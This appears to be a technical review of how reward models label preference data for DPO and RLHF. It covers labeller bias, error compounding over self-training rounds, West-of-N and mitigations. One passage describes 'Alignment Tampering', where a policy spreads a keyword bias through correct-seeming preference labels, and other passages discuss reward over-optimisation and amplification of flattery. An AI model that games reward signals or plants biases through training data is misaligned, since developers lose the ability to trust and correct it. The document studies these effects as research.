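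That conclusion depends heavily on INF-ORM. Across all nine labellers, the correlation between RewardBench accuracy and length-controlled win rate is about 0.2 for Llama and 0.3 for Gemma. Without INF-ORM, it is about 0.7 and 0.9, although eight labellers based on two reward models provide little evidence either way. The choice of measure also matters, because INF-ORM's labels gave Gemma the highest plain win rate of all. Still, INF-ORM has 35 times as many parameters as GRM and is nearly eight points more accurate, but its labels raised the length-controlled win rate over GRM's by only 3.1 points for Llama and 0.2 for Gemma.

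Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, studied the same problem with people as judges. Nine reward models labelled the same 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on each set of labels, and visitors to Chatbot Arena voted on the trained models' answers. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. With so few reward models, all with high scores, this negative correlation could easily be due to chance.

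Benchmark scores may overstate how well a reward model labels data, because some benchmark pairs contain an answer that someone has deliberately spoiled, while a labeller usually has to choose between natural answers from the same model. Frick and colleagues built a test from pairs of such natural answers, one correct and one incorrect. ArmoRM chose the correct answer 61% of the time and Skywork's first 27-billion-parameter reward model 56%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

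Evidence from reinforcement learning is similar. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier papers in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily lead to stronger policies. Malik and colleagues consider accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good results. These findings apply only partly to labelling, because a preference pair records which response scored higher but not the size of the scores.

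### SimPO's change of labeller

The best-known example of a better labeller producing a better policy comes from Meng and colleagues, who developed SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. SimPO compares the average log probability per token of the two responses and trains the policy until the chosen response leads by a set amount. In their first experiments, PairRM labelled Llama's answers, and the trained policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.7%. When they switched to ArmoRM, the win rate rose to 53.7%, and the answers did not get longer.

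The new labels also helped eight other training methods, by between 1 and 11 points. DPO, for instance, went from 40.3% to 48.2%.

PairRM is pairwise and ArmoRM is scalar, but the result doesn't show that scalar reward models are better labellers. ArmoRM also has 8 billion parameters, 20 times as many as PairRM, and its training data was different. Either of these differences could explain the result. Ye and colleagues' better-controlled comparison found no significant difference in accuracy between scalar and pairwise reward models.

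Some of SimPO's nine-point gain may not come from the labels, because Meng and colleagues also raised SimPO's version of $\beta$ from 2.5 to 10 and the required lead from 1.4 to 3. The learning rate matters just as much. When they halved it, the policy trained on ArmoRM's labels reached only 44.6%, about the same as the original policy trained on PairRM's labels at the full rate.

Such results vary between research groups. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, trained the same Llama model on the ArmoRM-labelled data and got 44.5% with SimPO and 40.8% with DPO. They measured 29.7% for the starting model, while Meng and colleagues had measured 26.0%. A difference of several points between labellers is therefore informative only if the same researchers trained and tested both policies.

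### Reward models and language models as labellers

General-purpose language models sometimes disagree with reward models about which response is better. Pan and colleagues scored responses with the second version of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model and found that a language model used as a judge ranked them differently on 10,000 prompts. They trained policies with DPO on the data each labeller had selected, and the reward model's selection worked better. This is a little surprising, since that reward model is right less than half the time on the hard pairs of RM-Bench. But the comparison was a side check to justify using the reward model's scores, and it provides little evidence about stronger judges.

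*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares GPT-4o with two reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge. All three labelled the same 80,000 prompts and responses from the public Tülu collection. The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did on Arena-Hard after DPO on each set of labels.

| Labeller | Arena-Hard score |
| --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | 51.9 |
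| 7-billion-parameter reasoning model | 53.8 |
| 32-billion-parameter reasoning model | 55.4 |

Each score is uncertain by roughly two to three points, so the ranking of the labellers is not certain. Each of the three sets of labels improved the policy by more than 33 points, while the choice of labeller made a difference of at most 3.5 points.

### False statements and lost skills

A labeller that prefers fluent but false answers could make a policy less truthful. Shinoda and colleagues tested their policies on TruthfulQA, which contains questions that tend to attract false answers. Gemma scored 62.8 after training on GRM's labels and 60.0 after training on FsfairX's. Llama did slightly better with FsfairX's labels (59.2) than with GRM's (58.5). Suppressing the style neurons improved three of the four scores, by at most one point.

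One of their sample answers shows that removing a style bias doesn't remove false statements. Asked who Larry Page is, the Llama policy trained on GRM's labels ended its answer with a list of facts under bold headings. After the researchers suppressed the neurons, the trained policy dropped the list but falsely claimed that Page had gone on to run Alphabet's "Other Bets" division until Jeff Dean replaced him in 2021. The original Llama's answer also contained errors, so the false statements may not come from the labels.

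*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) has more direct evidence. Its labeller combines a reward model's score with separate checks of facts and explicit instructions. Policies trained with DPO on these labels did better than policies trained on ArmoRM's labels, especially on factual questions and instruction following. Policies therefore seem to be somewhat less accurate when the reward model that labelled their data misses factual errors.

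Preference training often improves truthfulness. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, all nine methods raised Llama's TruthfulQA score, whether PairRM or ArmoRM labelled the data. The score was higher with ArmoRM than with PairRM for six methods and lower for three, including DPO, so ArmoRM, the better labeller for win rates, was not consistently better for truthfulness.

Some damage comes from the training rather than the labeller. Meng and colleagues' best Llama policy scored 57.4 on a test of school mathematics, down from 78.5 before training. A policy trained with the same labeller at half the learning rate scored 77.0. Training on ArmoRM's labels did not harm Gemma's performance in mathematics at any learning rate they tried.

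### Values from the base model

Reward models can also have biases that don't come from preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier comparison of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

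Of the ten models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", relatively higher, while those built on Gemma did the same for words about relationships, such as "friends". The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the original language models assign to these words. It also persisted when they trained new reward models from both families on identical data.

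They predict that policies trained with these reward models would pick up the same values. This may not hold in practice, because one-word answers are very different from the paragraphs that a labeller normally scores, where accuracy and clarity probably matter more than a preference for one kind of value. Shinoda and colleagues' policies would be a good place to look for the effect, because GRM is built on Gemma, FsfairX on Llama, and both labelled the same answers.

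Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment that changes only the labeller and measures flattery or refusals. The formula for the lowest-loss policy applies to any feature of a response, so a labeller that favours flattering answers should make the policy more flattering. The size of this effect after one pass of training is unknown.

### Judges with biases of their own

Most of these comparisons use a language model to judge the trained policy. If the judge and the labeller both favour bold text, the policy learns to use more of it and gets a higher score from the judge. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Length control doesn't adjust for formatting or a confident tone.

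The ranking of the labellers can also depend on the judge and the test. For Llama, INF-ORM's labels gave the best length-controlled win rate of the three uncorrected labellers on AlpacaEval 2, but the worst score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o was the judge (7.42, compared with 7.45 for GRM and 7.64 for FsfairX). Cao and colleagues repeated one of their comparisons with a different judge and got similar gains. This makes it less likely that the gains came from a quirk of one judge, but it doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share.

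Human votes avoid the biases of model judges, though length and formatting can sway people too. Meng and colleagues submitted a Gemma policy trained on ArmoRM's labels to Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. It ranked 25th in September 2024, while the original Gemma model ranked 36th. So training on labels from a reward model that makes many mistakes still produced a policy that people preferred to the original.

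Tests with fixed answers can be scored without a judge. Pan and colleagues used the Skywork model's scores to pair responses to UltraFeedback prompts, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the pairs and averaged the results of three training runs. For the "lowest two" row, they paired the two lowest-scored of five responses to each prompt and used the higher-scored one as the chosen response.

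| Training data | TruthfulQA | School mathematics | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 46.8 | 76.8 | 12.7 |
| Lowest two | 56.1 | 79.3 | 25.8 |
| Best and worst | 62.2 | 80.4 | 36.5 |

Even the pairs made from the two lowest-scored responses improved the policy on all three tests. The quality of the chosen response mattered most. When Pan and colleagues kept the worst response as the rejected one and improved the chosen one, the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. A labeller's mistakes about which response is best therefore probably do more harm than its mistakes about which is worst.

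## Repeated labelling and reward models trained on their own labels

Developers often label data more than once. Dong and colleagues ran three rounds of a *relabelling loop*, in which the newest policy writes the responses and the same reward model labels them each time.

In a *self-training loop*, a reward model called the *teacher* labels new responses. Developers then train another reward model, the *student*, on those labels, usually together with the original human comparisons. The student can become the teacher for the next round.

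### What it takes for errors to compound

A common worry about both loops is that errors compound. For example, *GRAM-R2* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of errors from noisy labels as a principal challenge in self-training. The argument is that a labeller gets some labels wrong and the model trained on them learns the mistakes. That model then writes or labels the next round's data, so the mistakes return in the new labels and grow because nothing from outside corrects them.

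The early steps of the argument are sound, at least for systematic errors such as length bias, which trained policies pick up. The last step is less certain, because an error can return in every round without growing. Suppose each round adds one unit of new error and passes on a fraction $g$ of the old error. If $g$ is 0.5, the total after each round is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, never exceeding 2. If $g$ is 1, the total rises by one unit per round. Errors compound like debt only if $g$ is above 1. At 1.5, the totals after the first three rounds are 1, 2.5 and 4.75.

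### Three rounds with the same labeller

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, first on 12,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons and then for two more rounds on its own responses, labelled by the reward model UltraRM-13B. In every round, they deliberately added errors by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs. The table shows how often a small GPT-4.1 model preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before DPO.

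| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

UltraRM makes mistakes, so even the top row contains labelling errors. The policy still improved in every round, though by less each time. With half the labels flipped, they contain no information, and the policy hardly changed. With 70% flipped, they favour the worse response more often than not, and the policy declined by more in each round than in the one before. This is the clearest sign of compounding in the experiment, but few real labellers are wrong that often.

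The row with 10% flips is closer to practice but harder to interpret. The win rate fell by 1.8 points in the third round, which could be chance, since the standard error on 1,000 prompts is about 1.5 points. But on prompts from UltraFeedback, which the policy had not trained on, the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. UltraRM's score for the policy's answers also fell, whereas over-optimisation would have raised it.

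The moving reference model may be partly responsible. Standard DPO in this experiment used the previous round's policy as the reference. When Fu and Xue instead used a weighted average of all the policies so far, the third round reached 68.4% with 10% flips. With no flips, it reached 70.8%, compared with 63.9% for standard DPO, so the averaging does more than protect against wrong labels.

### Continuing from the last model or starting again

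In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait grows stronger when each model trains on the previous model's responses. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) They gave the first model one of seven traits, such as flattery, misanthropy or a superstitious belief in luck. GPT-4o mini rated the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. A rise of at least 15 points in the fourth training cycle or later counted as amplification.

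When each new model started from the original model and imitated its predecessor's chat responses, the trait usually faded or stayed the same. When the models wrote documents instead of chat responses, 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. The rare cases of amplification in chat did not reliably recur. Roe and colleagues reran one case in which the belief in luck had grown, using ten new random seeds, and it did not grow in any of them. A case involving flattery recurred in five of ten reruns.

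With DPO, by contrast, traits grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued training the latest model. The chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. The judge still rated the answers as fairly coherent, although their sentences became very short. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model. The exception was training with a constant learning rate and a large dataset per cycle, where the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

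Simple arithmetic shows why the starting point matters. Let the gap be how much stronger the trait is in the latest model than in the original, measured in log-odds. The chosen and rejected responses differ by this gap. Suppose that a cycle of DPO adds $k$ times the gap to the model it starts from. Then

$$
\text{continued: } \text{new gap} = (1 + k) \times \text{gap} \qquad\qquad \text{restarted: } \text{new gap} = k \times \text{gap}
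$$

With $k$ at 0.5, a gap of 1 grows to 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 over three cycles of continued training, but shrinks to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.13 with restarts. Continued training amplifies the trait for any positive $k$, while restarted training amplifies it only if $k$ is above 1. The exception is consistent with this, because a constant learning rate and a large dataset make each cycle's training stronger, but the arithmetic doesn't explain why the growth then stopped.

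These experiments used no reward model. They always labelled the newest model's response as chosen, which Roe and colleagues present as a stylised version of users who keep preferring recent models. In an ordinary relabelling loop, the current policy generates both responses and the reward model picks between them. The difference between chosen and rejected responses then depends on the reward model's bias and on how much the policy's responses vary, not on how far the policy has already moved. Training on labels from a reward model slightly biased towards flattery would therefore probably add a similar amount of flattery in each round, and less once nearly every response was flattering.

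The advice to restart still makes sense for such a loop, because it stops those additions from accumulating in the model's weights. Dong and colleagues' loop is an intermediate case, because each round continued from the previous policy but the DPO loss still measured drift from the starting policy.

The experiments were also small. They used modest datasets, 12 test questions per trait, and models from only two families, Qwen3 and Llama 3.

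### When the better answers carry the bias

A bias can also enter preference data through the policy's responses, even if the labeller is right about every pair. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a policy to demonstrate this in *Alignment Tampering*. When a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of the policy's answers were helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", and the rest were unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it.

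GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-ranked responses formed a preference pair. Only the chosen response contained the keyword in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. GPT-4.1 did not favour the keyword itself, since it preferred the version without it in 79.4% of pairs with otherwise similar content. When 20 people picked the best and worst responses to 1,000 of the prompts, only the best response contained the keyword in 36.05% of pairs, and only the worst did in 1.31%.

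The pairs record which answer was better but not why. A reward model trained on them scored the keyword version higher in 76.9% of pairs with similar content. When Hahm and colleagues trained the policy on the pairs with DPO, the share of its answers containing the keyword rose from 19% to 100%. Reinforcement learning with the new reward model had the same effect.

The most relevant test of scalar reward models as labellers used four existing ones, including one from Skywork, that had never seen this policy's data. All four preferred answers without the keyword when the content was otherwise similar. But when they selected the best of several responses, the share containing the keyword still rose with the number of responses, because they were choosing better answers and those tended to mention AI. The test covered only selection, not DPO training on these reward models' labels. However,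 best-and-worst selection picks the chosen response in the same way, so a dataset built with them would probably also teach a model to use the keyword.

The policy is highly artificial, because the researchers deliberately made nearly all of its answers bad when they lacked the keyword. In a milder version, the answers with the keyword were only slightly better, and choosing the best of 16 still raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When answers with and without the keyword were about equally good, the share did not rise. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a link between quality and an unwanted feature arises in ordinary training. Mild links seem likely, such as the one between an answer's length and how much information it contains, but a link as strong as the one in the original policy would be unusual.

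The bias can also spread to other models through the data. The researchers trained reward models on the biased pairs, then used them in reinforcement learning on two ordinary models that had no link between quality and the keyword. The keyword's share of answers rose from 10.0% to 21.4% for a Qwen model and from 11.0% to 15.0% for a Llama model. Reusing an old preference dataset for a new policy could have a similar effect.

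These results are compatible with those of Roe and colleagues. Imitation copies a model's typical output, so there is no particular reason for a trait to become more common. Selection favours some responses over others, so any trait that tends to accompany the favoured responses can become far more common in a single round.

### West-of-N

Self-training is an old idea in machine learning, going back to at least 1965. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, applied it to reward models. The name combines "best of N" and "worst of N". Their main experiment used Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries and had four steps:

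1. They trained a pairwise reward model, the teacher, on half of the human comparisons.
2. For each post in the other half, they ignored the human labels and sampled 64 new summaries from the policy.
3. The teacher ran a knockout to find the best and the worst summary, which became a preference pair.
4. They trained a new reward model, the student, on equal parts of human comparisons and these pairs.

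A knockout of this kind takes 94 comparisons per post, while comparing every pair would take 2,016. The researchers wanted to use the student in reinforcement learning, so it has to score summaries one at a time. It outputs "good" or "bad" for each summary, so its score presumably comes from the probability of "good".

The table compares this student with others trained on different pairs. The second column covers only test pairs with high-confidence human labels. The last column shows how often each reward model's top choice from 64 summaries beat a single summary from the policy, according to a separate model trained on held-out human comparisons.

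| Student's training data | Accuracy | Accuracy, high-confidence pairs | Win rate of its picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human comparisons only | 70.9 | 78.0 | 85.2 |
| Plus labels for two random summaries | 70.2 | 76.6 | 85.0 |
| Plus best against a random summary | 69.5 | 76.1 | 87.0 |
| Plus best against worst | 72.5 | 79.7 | 90.4 |

Plain self-training, in which the teacher labels two random summaries, made the student slightly worse. Pace and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels, since the teacher has to decide every pair, however close the two summaries are in quality. When the pair was the best and worst of 64 summaries, the teacher only had to get an easy comparison right, and the student improved on all three measures.

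However, the student only matched its pairwise teacher in accuracy, as both were right on 72.5% of the human test pairs. On this test, the extra labels seem to have brought a scalar model up to the level of a pairwise one. That is useful because the student scores each response in one pass, without comparisons, but it isn't evidence that a reward model can keep becoming more accurate by training on its own labels.

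West-of-N improved accuracy by up to about 2.3 points, while doubling the number of human comparisons improved it by roughly one point. The researchers think the new pairs helped more because they are on-policy, whereas many of the human comparisons involve summaries unlike the policy's own. The method helped with all six starting datasets, including ones without human labels, but it helped less when the teacher was less accurate. This fits the idea that wrong labels limit self-training, though they did not make it fail here.

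### A guarantee with demanding assumptions

Pace and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, people prefer the selected best response to the selected worst one with probability at least $1 - 2e$. Here $e$ is the largest difference, on any pair, between the probability the teacher gives that people prefer the first response and the true probability.

The proof is short. Let $T(y, y')$ be the teacher's probability that $y$ beats $y'$, and $P(y, y')$ the true one. Let $c$ and $d$ be the selected best and worst responses, and $a$ and $b$ the two sampled responses with the clearest true preference. Then

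$$
P(c, d) \;\ge\; T(c, d) - e \;\ge\; T(a, b) - e \;\ge\; P(a, b) - 2e
$$

The first and third steps hold because the teacher's probability is never wrong by more than $e$. The second holds because the method selects the pair with the highest teacher probability. If the policy can produce a pair on which people's preference is almost certain, a large enough sample will contain one, so $P(a, b)$ approaches 1 and the guarantee approaches $1 - 2e$.

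If the largest error is 0.05, people prefer the chosen response at least 90% of the time. If it is 0.25, that minimum falls to 50%.

The limit on the error has to hold for every pair, and a low average error doesn't ensure that. Suppose a teacher is usually within 0.02 of the truth but gives a fluent false answer a 99% chance of being preferred to an honest one, when only 10% of people would prefer it. Then $e$ is 0.89 and the guarantee is −78%, which is meaningless. Selection also favours such pairs, because it picks the pair with the highest teacher probability.

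The other assumption is that the true preference in at least one pair is almost certain. This is reasonable if the policy sometimes writes a broken answer, but less so if the policy is reliable or the choice is a matter of taste. If the clearest true preference in the group is 80%, the same proof guarantees only $0.8 - 2e$, which is 70% when the largest error $e$ is 0.05.

The proof also requires finding the pair with the highest teacher probability, which a knockout may miss in practice. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is. As the number of samples rose to 64, GPT-4 agreed with a larger share of the labels, and eventually agreed with them more often than with high-confidence human labels.

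Pace and colleagues looked for over-optimisation of the teacher and found none with up to 64 samples. This is reassuring for normal use but doesn't test the theorem's weak point very hard. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measure how far selection moves responses from the policy's usual output, and the best of 64 scores only 1.8 on their measure, compared with 2.2 for the best of 400.

### Repeating West-of-N

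Pace and colleagues also repeated the procedure on the Reddit summaries. They trained the policy with reinforcement learning, sampled new summaries from it and used the latest student as the next teacher. Further rounds reduced the gain in accuracy on human test pairs but significantly improved the summaries that the reward model picked from a group.

They see this as the benefit of on-policy data. The human test pairs mostly contain summaries from other sources, so a reward model can become better at judging the policy's own summaries without doing better on that test. Alternatively, the reward model may be drifting away from human judgement, and the model judging the summaries may not detect this because it was trained on the same kind of human data. Human ratings of the later picks would help decide between these explanations.

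Even if the favourable reading is right, the experiment doesn't show that a reward model can improve by training only on its own labels. Half of the training data in every round was human comparisons, which would limit how far any error could spread.

### Newer self-trained reward models

Recent methods are also designed to keep doubtful labels out of the training data. For GRAM-R2, Wang and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a million labelled pairs, then ran three rounds of self-training with half a million unlabelled pairs each. The model judged each new pair several times, and the majority verdict became the label if the model was confident enough. A separate model wrote an explanation for each verdict, and simple rules removed faulty explanations.

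GRAM-R2 scored 85.7 on RM-Bench, compared with 76.0 for a scalar reward model trained on the same labelled pairs. It also learned to write out its reasoning, so the self-made labels probably account for only part of the lead. Accuracy generally rose as the data grew to 2.5 million examples, with the largest gains over the first 1.5 million. This suggests that later rounds helped less, but there is no sign that errors were compounding.

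A majority vote doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses the labels from earlier rounds. Its pairwise model judges each pair eight times, and each verdict counts as +1 or −1. The average verdict is added to the average of the pair's past labels, and the sign of the sum is the new label. If the current average is −0.2 and the past average is 0.5, the sum is 0.3 and the label is positive. If the sum is zero, the pair gets no label.

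| Version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model | Average over five benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 70.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 72.5 |
| Majority vote only | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM | 73.5 |
| ConsistRM without past labels | 70.4 |

Without the past labels, the model ended up performing slightly worse than it had at the start. Liang and colleagues attribute the small gain from majority voting to a growing bias in the labels late in training, which would mean that errors were building up. But past labels can preserve early mistakes as well as correct judgements. The training also depended partly on human labels, which the researchers had used to remove pairs that the model already judged correctly every time.

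Both of these models write text, whereas *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) self-trains a scalar reward model that learns the tastes of individual users. The model labels single responses as good or bad for a given user, but each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, so the same threshold may not work for every prompt. A small penalty during training therefore pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. With an average of exactly zero, scores of 101 and 100 on one prompt and 1 and 0 on another would both become 0.5 and −0.5, and a single threshold could separate the good responses from the bad.

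Xu and colleagues then use only each user's real choices to estimate how likely that user is to prefer a response with a given score. They don't label responses whose estimate is uncertain. After each round, they discard all the labels the reward model produced and retrain it from random weights, so a mistake can persist only if the new labels repeat it.

On summaries, the model predicted 70.7% of known users' choices, compared with 65.3% for a method with the same architecture that used only the labelled pairs. The best alternative, which also did not use self-training, reached 70.0%. Every round still included real choices from each user, as in West-of-N.

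*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) finds that, in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, wrong labels produced by the model itself are the main cause of training collapse. Replacing a well-chosen subset of these labels with true ones prevented collapse, while other ways of choosing which labels to correct did not. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) trains a model that scores each step of a solution and uses its predictions to revise its own training labels over several rounds. When a prediction differs strongly from a label, the method treats the label as more likely to be wrong than the prediction. This is sensible when few labels are wrong, as was the case after an earlier filtering step. If many labels are wrong, or if they have a bias that the model shares, the method could replace correct labels with incorrect ones.

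### Fresh labels in every round

Errors are less likely to build up if each round adds new information from outside the loop. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained a small reward model in each of four rounds. In each round, a fixed 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts in place of people.

Over-optimisation tended to decrease with each round, although the gains mostly levelled off after three rounds and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on the data from all rounds together worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was reliable, whereas policies that built on earlier ones often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The policies had only 410 million parameters, so the numbers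 may not hold for large models, but Roe and colleagues also found an advantage to restarting for DPO.

Hahm and colleagues tried the same remedy on their biased policy, with GPT-4.1 labelling new responses in each round. The bias grew at about the same rate in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and much more slowly in the fifth. By then, nearly all new responses contained the keyword, so most new pairs had it in both responses and no longer trained the reward model to prefer it. But the policy's answers also improved more slowly in the fifth round, because the keyword and answer quality were closely linked in this policy.

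## Ways to find and limit labelling errors

Restarting models and collecting fresh labels can stop errors from building up over several rounds. Developers can also reduce errors within a single round by training a less biased reward model, treating its doubtful labels with caution, checking the finished dataset or getting labels from another source.

### Training a less biased reward model

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds a second objective to reward model training. A small extra network learns to predict which of two responses is longer from the difference between their final hidden states. The reward model learns to predict annotators' choices while also making length harder for the extra network to predict. If the hidden states contained no information about length, the score couldn't depend on it.

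The method works best on biases that the researchers planted themselves. They took about 72,000 preference pairs and added some in which a response counted as better only because it was in bold (0.7% of the training data) or formatted as a list (1.4%). Even with so few of these pairs, an ordinary reward model trained on the data preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Their method reduced both figures to about 52% or less, where 50% would mean no preference.

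Length bias was harder to remove. On RM-Bench, the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. The training pairs don't obviously explain this bias, since their chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones. Still, a policy trained by reinforcement learning with this reward model averaged 66.2 on nine benchmarks, compared with 63.9 for the best competing method, and its answers were shorter.

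The researchers didn't use their reward model to label preference pairs, so the evidence that the method reduces labelling errors is indirect. The method also removes only biases that someone has already identified and can detect in the training data.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, using Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model. In some runs they subtracted up to 8 points from the score per 100 tokens.

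| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also became more confident and much less accurate. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. A likely reason is that caveats take up words and reward models already score confident text higher, so leaving out caveats is an easy way to shorten an answer. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the damage.

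Labelling may have the same problem. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiment, the length penalty on GRM's scores also made Gemma use more exclamation marks. Lamparth and colleagues found another link between biases in 14,375 answers to people who described a conflict and whom Reddit users considered at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, so penalising length could favour flattery. However, flattery did not change significantly in the reinforcement learning experiment.

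They also retested a published correction that estimates the effect of length on the score and subtracts it. Across all AlpacaEval responses, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. The second result is the one that matters for preference data, because labelling only compares responses to the same prompt.

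A survey of 30 published corrections to reward models found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. The survey recommends using the corrected reward model to select or train on responses from at least two policies, then measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as quality. When the reward model is used for labelling, developers can do much of this checking before any training by comparing the chosen and rejected responses on these traits.

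### Dropping close pairs

The simplest precaution during labelling is to discard pairs with small margins. If quality and scoring error are again independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1, the chance that a label is wrong is $\Phi(-\text{margin}/2)$, which is 40% at a margin of 0.5, 16% at a margin of 2 and 2% at a margin of 4. If pairs are drawn at random, discarding those with a margin below 2 would cut the share of wrong labels from 25% to 8%, but it would also remove 68% of the data.

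Another reason to discard near ties is that when two answers are equally good and differ mainly in style, the policy can learn little from them except the style. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows, for a simplified policy, that a DPO update follows the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses, so shared features cancel out.

Filtering doesn't help with systematic errors, though, and can make them worse. If the scoring error in the example came entirely from length, the chosen response would be longer than the rejected one by 0.8 standard deviations on average before filtering and by 1.5 afterwards. Fewer labels would be wrong, but length would better predict which response was chosen.

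The exact threshold may matter little. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tested minimum gaps of one to five points between scores based on written criteria. The strictest filter reduced the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, yet the length-controlled win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. There was no run without a filter, so the experiment can't show whether filtering helped. Results from Xiao and colleagues suggest that it can, because their pairs with the smallest gaps produced the weakest policies.

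### Soft labels

Developers can also keep close pairs and train on the probability that people prefer each response, as Mistral does, so they don't have to choose a threshold. For the two answers about autumn leaves, a soft label of 0.504 barely changes the policy.

Soft labels carry over any errors in the reward model's probabilities. If a reward model adds 1 to the score of the longer response, for example, two equally good responses get a soft label that favours the longer one with 73% probability. Soft labels therefore help when the probabilities reflect the reward model's uncertainty, but not when the model gives a high probability to the wrong response.

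### Several reward models

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the part of the error that they don't share. If each model's error has variance 1 and a fraction $\rho$ of that variance is common to all $k$ models, the variance of the average error is

$$
\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{k}
$$

Averaging the scores of four models with no shared error reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.25, and the chance of mislabelling a pair with a true gap of 1 falls from 24% to 8%. If the models share half of their error variance, the chance falls only to 19%, and no number of models can bring it below 16%.

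Reward models probably share much of their error, because many learn from the same public preference data. The three reward models in Shinoda and colleagues' experiment all favoured bold text, so averaging their scores would not remove that preference. Averaging might reduce the preference for exclamation marks, which was weak in FsfairX.

Developers who combine reward models should first put the scores for each prompt on a common scale. Otherwise the model with the widest range of scores will determine most of the labels. Keeping only the pairs on which all the models agree avoids this problem, but it keeps the mistakes they all make.

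### A second opinion on close pairs

Developers can send close pairs to a better judge instead of discarding them. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, do this during reinforcement learning. A fast reward model handles most pairs, and the uncertain ones go to a slower language model that can reason in writing. On reward model benchmarks, this worked significantly better than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

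In the example with normal errors, 38% of random pairs have a margin below 1, but they contain 62% of the wrong labels. Relabelling those pairs with a perfect judge would reduce the overall error rate from 25% to about 10%. A real judge would reduce it less, because these pairs are also the hardest to judge. A pairwise reward model is a natural choice of judge.

Human annotators could also check close pairs, but at two to five dollars per comparison, checking 38% of 100,000 pairs would cost roughly $77,000 to $192,000. People disagree most when two answers are nearly equal, so one more vote on such a pair adds little. Checking only close pairs also misses those the reward model mislabels by a wide margin, for example because it gives a high score to a fluent but false answer. Some of the budget should therefore go to a random sample of pairs with wide margins.

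### Auditing a finished dataset

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) used the reward model FsfairX to check five public preference datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. It agreed more often with the fifth, a code dataset, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features are easier to spot. A second reward model gave broadly similar results.

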